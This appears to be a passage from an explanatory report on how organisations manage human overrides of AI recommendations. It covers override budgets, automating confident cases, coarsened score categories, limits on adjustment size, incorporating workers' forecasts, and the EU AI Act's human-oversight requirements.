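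How patient she should be also depends on how the gains vary. In each row below, an override gains nothing half the time and €50 on average otherwise, so the February threshold is always €25.

| Gain, when there is one | Chance of using the override in February |
|---|---|
| Always €50 | 50% |
| Any amount from €0 to €100 | 38% |
| Usually €10, but €410 one time in ten | 5% |

In the last row, most of the override's value comes from the small chance of a €410 gain in March. Using the override for a €10 gain in February would give up that chance. If every gain is €50, waiting can't lead to a larger one, so she should take the first.

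Pokharel and colleagues prove that the best rate of overriding depends on how the gains are distributed, not on their size. If every gain in the example were ten times as large, the thresholds would be too, and the manager would override equally often. In their simulation with 20 decisions and five overrides, rare large gains led to saving most overrides until near the end, while more uniform gains led to using them at a nearly constant rate. A company therefore shouldn't assume that a manager who has unused overrides in the middle of a quarter trusts the system too much.

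The model shows how to use a limited number of overrides, but not why a company should limit them. In the model, the manager knows exactly what each override would gain and never makes a harmful one, so removing the limit would always improve her results. A company has reason to set a limit because real overrides can do harm, as unrestricted overrides did at the vending company. A manager who is unsure of the gain would have to compare her best estimate of it with the threshold.

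Pokharel and colleagues compared the model with records from homelessness services in St Louis from 2008 to 2014. Caseworkers placed households in emergency shelter or in transitional housing, which was scarcer and offered more stability. The caseworkers received no recommendations from an algorithm. The researchers later fitted a simple decision tree to the placements and counted each placement that differed from the tree's prediction as an override.

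When more households had left transitional housing the week before, caseworkers were less likely to choose shelter for a household that the tree would have put in housing. The odds were 19% lower for every 4.4 extra departures. The odds of any override were also 24% higher on Mondays than from Tuesday to Friday, and overrides were more common at the start of the financial year.

These patterns are consistent with people overriding more freely when they have less to lose by it, but they don't show that the caseworkers were managing a budget. Households placed on Mondays may have been in worse difficulty after waiting all weekend. Some of the apparent overrides may also reflect facts that the simple tree left out. Pokharel and colleagues treat the results as descriptive.

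### Leaving the confident cases to the AI

A company can also let the AI decide some cases alone and give people only the rest. The August 2026 version of *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, the fact-checking study from an earlier section, works out where to draw that line. Agarwal and colleagues compare the AI's accuracy at each level of confidence with the accuracy of people who have seen its prediction. The company should automate a case if:

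AI's chance of being right > chance that a person who sees its prediction is right

In practice, people override confident AI predictions too often. If they combined these predictions with their own information perfectly, there would be no reason to automate any decisions.

In July 2024, 1,501 US adults recruited online each judged whether 30 statements based on Wikipedia were true. For each statement, they saw GPT-4o's probability that it was true, which the researchers had adjusted to match how often such statements were true. Participants earned more for accurate answers and could search the web, which GPT-4o could not do.

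When the AI gave a probability of 50%, participants were right 62% of the time, so their judgment improved on the AI's. But when it gave a probability below 33% or above 69%, they would have done better by accepting its answer. The best policy was therefore to automate those cases and send the rest to people, along with the AI's prediction.

In September 2024, the researchers tested five policies on a new group of 2,000 participants. The table also shows the AI's accuracy on its own.

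| Policy | Right answers |
|---|---|
| People decide every case without AI | 68.9% |
| People decide every case and see the exact prediction | 72.3% |
| People decide every case and see one of three levels | 72.5% |
| AI decides every case | 73.3% |
| AI decides confident cases, people decide the rest without its prediction | 74.7% |
| AI decides confident cases, people decide the rest with its prediction | 74.9% |

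Dividing the cases between people and the AI produced almost all the benefit. Showing people the prediction on the uncertain cases added only 0.2 points, which could be due to chance. This makes sense because people learn very little from a probability near 50%. Dividing the cases also saved time. Under the best policy, people spent about 20 seconds per statement on average, counting automated statements as zero, compared with 45 seconds when they decided every case with the AI's prediction.

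A company could set its own cut-offs using past decisions in which managers saw the AI's confidence, if it knows which decisions were right. That would be hard for a bank, which can't check whether the applicants it refused would have repaid their loans. The company would also need confidence figures that match how often the AI has been right.

Automating high-confidence cases prevents managers from using information that the system lacks. If an ordering system predicts with high confidence that a car-parts shop needs 140 sets of brake pads, it will order them even if the manager knows that a garage that buys many of them is closing. A company could let managers report facts like this before the system decides, without letting them reopen every high-confidence case.

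The researchers also estimated what would happen with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model from mid-2026. The best policy would send a much smaller, though still substantial, share of cases to people, and would be only negligibly more accurate than full automation. This estimate assumes that people would respond to a given probability as they did in 2024, so the cut-offs stay the same, but fewer of the better model's predictions fall between them.

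Some companies divide the work by product instead of by confidence. Chicago Booth's *Robotic and human buyers* describes how Tmall, an online marketplace owned by Alibaba, let algorithms make restocking decisions that human buyers could not override. The algorithms were best for slow-moving goods, such as toilet brushes, and left buyers more time for top-selling products. A rule like this is easy to explain and doesn't require a confidence figure, but it also automates restocking for slow-moving products whose sales the algorithm can't predict well.

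### Showing a category instead of an exact score

Organisations that can't or don't want to let an AI make final decisions can still influence overrides by changing how much of the AI's output people see. In *Calibrated Coarsening*, Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025) propose replacing an exact score with a few categories and choosing the boundaries so that people make better decisions.

Suppose the AI gives an applicant a 55% chance of repaying, and approving is worthwhile above 50%. A loan officer who trusts her own judgement too much has a slightly bad impression of the applicant, and 55% isn't high enough to change her mind, so she wrongly rejects the application. If the screen shows only that the score is above 50%, she may approve it, because the score could be anything up to 100%.

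It also makes a score of 95% less persuasive, because that score looks the same as 55%, so the position of the boundary matters. Dreyfuss and Hoong show that when a company doesn't know what each officer thinks of an applicant, the best boundary is roughly the score at which someone relying only on the AI would switch from refusing a loan to approving it. If making a bad loan costs as much as refusing a good one, that score is a 50% chance of repayment. If a bad loan costs five times as much, it is about 83%.

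The researchers tested this on 150 loan officers, underwriters and processors, who reviewed simplified versions of real loan applications. Participants earned a 10-cent bonus for approving a loan that the borrower had repaid or refusing one that the borrower hadn't. They were randomly assigned to five groups. One had no AI, and another saw the AI's exact score. The other three saw only whether the score was above or below a boundary of 30%, 50% or 70%, depending on the group.

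The group with the 50% boundary made the most accurate decisions. Its accuracy was 4 percentage points higher than that of the group with exact scores and 6 points higher than that of the group without AI. This group also decided about 7% faster than the group with exact scores.

The 4-point gain closed 40% of the gap between the group with exact scores and the best possible decisions, so about 6 points remained. In this experiment, the specialists' own judgement added no useful information to the AI's score, so they would have done best by following the AI every time. Coarsening the scores led them to follow it more often, but a bank free to automate these decisions would have done better still.

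The experiment therefore can't show whether categories help managers who have useful private information. These managers may need the exact score to judge whether their evidence justifies an override.

Agarwal and colleagues' fact-checkers did about as well with three levels as with exact predictions. Dreyfuss and Hoong point out that the two studies reached opposite results in different settings. This may be because the fact-checkers could look things up, while the loan specialists had nothing useful to add. The fact-checkers also saw the average probability for each level, which is more informative than "above 50%". Neither study tested these explanations.

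AI helped some of the loan specialists much more than others. Men improved nearly four times as much as women, although men and women were about equally accurate without AI. Specialists with less experience also improved more. These comparisons are uncertain because each of the five groups had only about 30 people. Dreyfuss and Hoong predict that choosing a boundary for each person would raise accuracy by another 2.5 points. Agarwal and colleagues predicted little benefit from tailoring their own policy to individuals.

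Given a choice, more than half of the specialists preferred either a two-category signal or no AI to the exact score. Those who chose the two-category signal were willing to give up more than a third of their bonus per decision to get it.

### Allowing only small changes

A company can limit the size of overrides instead of their number. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2018) reports three studies in which participants, who were paid for accuracy, chose between their own forecasts and those of an imperfect algorithm. Participants were considerably more likely to choose the algorithm if they could modify its forecasts, and they performed better as a result, even when the researchers allowed only very small changes.

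The benefit came from getting people to use the algorithm at all. A company might therefore gain a lot by letting managers slightly adjust the recommendations of a system they are free to ignore, but less if they already have to start from the system's recommendation.

A limit on the size of overrides also blocks good ones along with bad ones. Suppose the ordering system recommends 140 wiper blades and 140 oil filters, and the manager of the car-parts shop wants to order 100 of each but can change each order by no more than 10%. As before, 140 is the right number for wiper blades, but 100 is right for oil filters because a taxi firm has left town.

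| | Right order | Order with no limit | Order with a 10% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wiper blades | 140 | 100 (40 too few) | 126 (14 too few) |
| Oil filters | 100 | 100 (correct) | 126 (26 too many) |

Her combined error is 40 either way. If she were limited to one override of any size, she could reduce the error to zero by overriding on oil filters, provided she realised that the taxi firm gave her a better reason to override there than she had on wiper blades. If she chose wiper blades instead, her combined error would be 80. A limit on number therefore suits managers who know which of their overrides are best, while a limit on size protects the company from large mistakes by managers who don't.

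Size limits also risk blocking useful changes to forecasts. In the forecasts that Goodwin and De Baets pooled, large downward adjustments were among the most useful. A company could let managers make small changes freely and ask for a specific reason for larger ones, so that they could still cut a forecast sharply after losing a customer.

### Putting workers' forecasts into the algorithm

Organisations can also use people's knowledge before the algorithm makes its recommendation. Kohei Kawaguchi studied this in a field experiment with a company that runs drinks vending machines in the Tokyo area. His algorithm recommended which products to stock and when to experiment with new ones (Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, 2023). On average, workers were reluctant to follow it, but they became more willing once it took their sales forecasts into account.

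According to HKUST (2022), the workers said they were reluctant mainly because of the extra work, much as the effort of changing prices affected the hotel managers. A lack of performance pay doesn't explain their reluctance, because they had incentives to increase sales.

Kawaguchi's result doesn't show why including workers' forecasts made them more willing to accept the recommendations. They may have liked having a say, but including a person's forecast also brings the recommendation closer to it. If the manager of the car-parts shop expects to need 100 sets of brake pads and the system would have recommended 140, giving her forecast a weight of a quarter lowers the recommendation to 130, which she may find easier to accept.

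The main advantage of this approach is that the company can decide how much weight to give each person's forecast. It can give more weight to a manager who forecasts new products well and less to one who usually guesses too low. Managers no longer have to combine their own judgement with the algorithm's, which people in the earlier experiments did badly. The spare-parts merchants who raised profit by adjusting demand forecasts also left the final stock decision to an algorithm. But Kawaguchi's workers could still refuse the recommendation, so asking for their forecasts didn't give the company the full benefit of the algorithm.

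### What European law requires

Some companies will also have to follow legal rules on overriding. The European Union's AI Act sets special requirements for "high-risk" AI systems, including human oversight under Article 14. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, providers must supply these systems so that the people overseeing them can disregard, override or reverse the output "in any particular situation". The overseers must also be able to decide not to use the system, and to stop it safely.

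Article 14 also requires that the people overseeing a system be able to understand its abilities and limitations, interpret its output correctly, and stay aware of "automation bias", the tendency to rely on a system automatically or too much. All of these requirements apply "as appropriate and proportionate" to the circumstances.

The article sets no numerical threshold for overriding. It doesn't specify how confident a person should be before overriding, or what override rate would show that oversight is working. The only number it gives for people's decisions applies to certain biometric identification systems where, with some exceptions, at least two people must separately confirm an identification before anyone acts on it.

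These rules do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them until 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, including employment and credit assessment, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives 2 August 2028 as the date for high-risk AI in regulated products. A system in use before the relevant date comes under the rules only if its design later changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change.

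The rules could restrict some of the limits described above. A cap of two overrides per vending machine raises no obvious problem, because stocking the machines isn't one of the high-risk uses. A bank that allowed its loan officers only two overrides a month would find it harder to show that they could override the system "in any particular situation". Automating all high-confidence loan decisions could raise the same difficulty. Categories leave officers free to override every recommendation, but the bank would still have to make sure that officers could interpret the categories correctly.

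Keeping a person in charge of every decision can reduce accuracy. In the fact-checking experiment, the best policy without automation was 2.4 percentage points less accurate than the best policy with it. The loss could be larger or smaller in lending or hiring, and a society may accept it so that a person can correct an unfair decision. But the legal right to override doesn't ensure that people will use it when they should.
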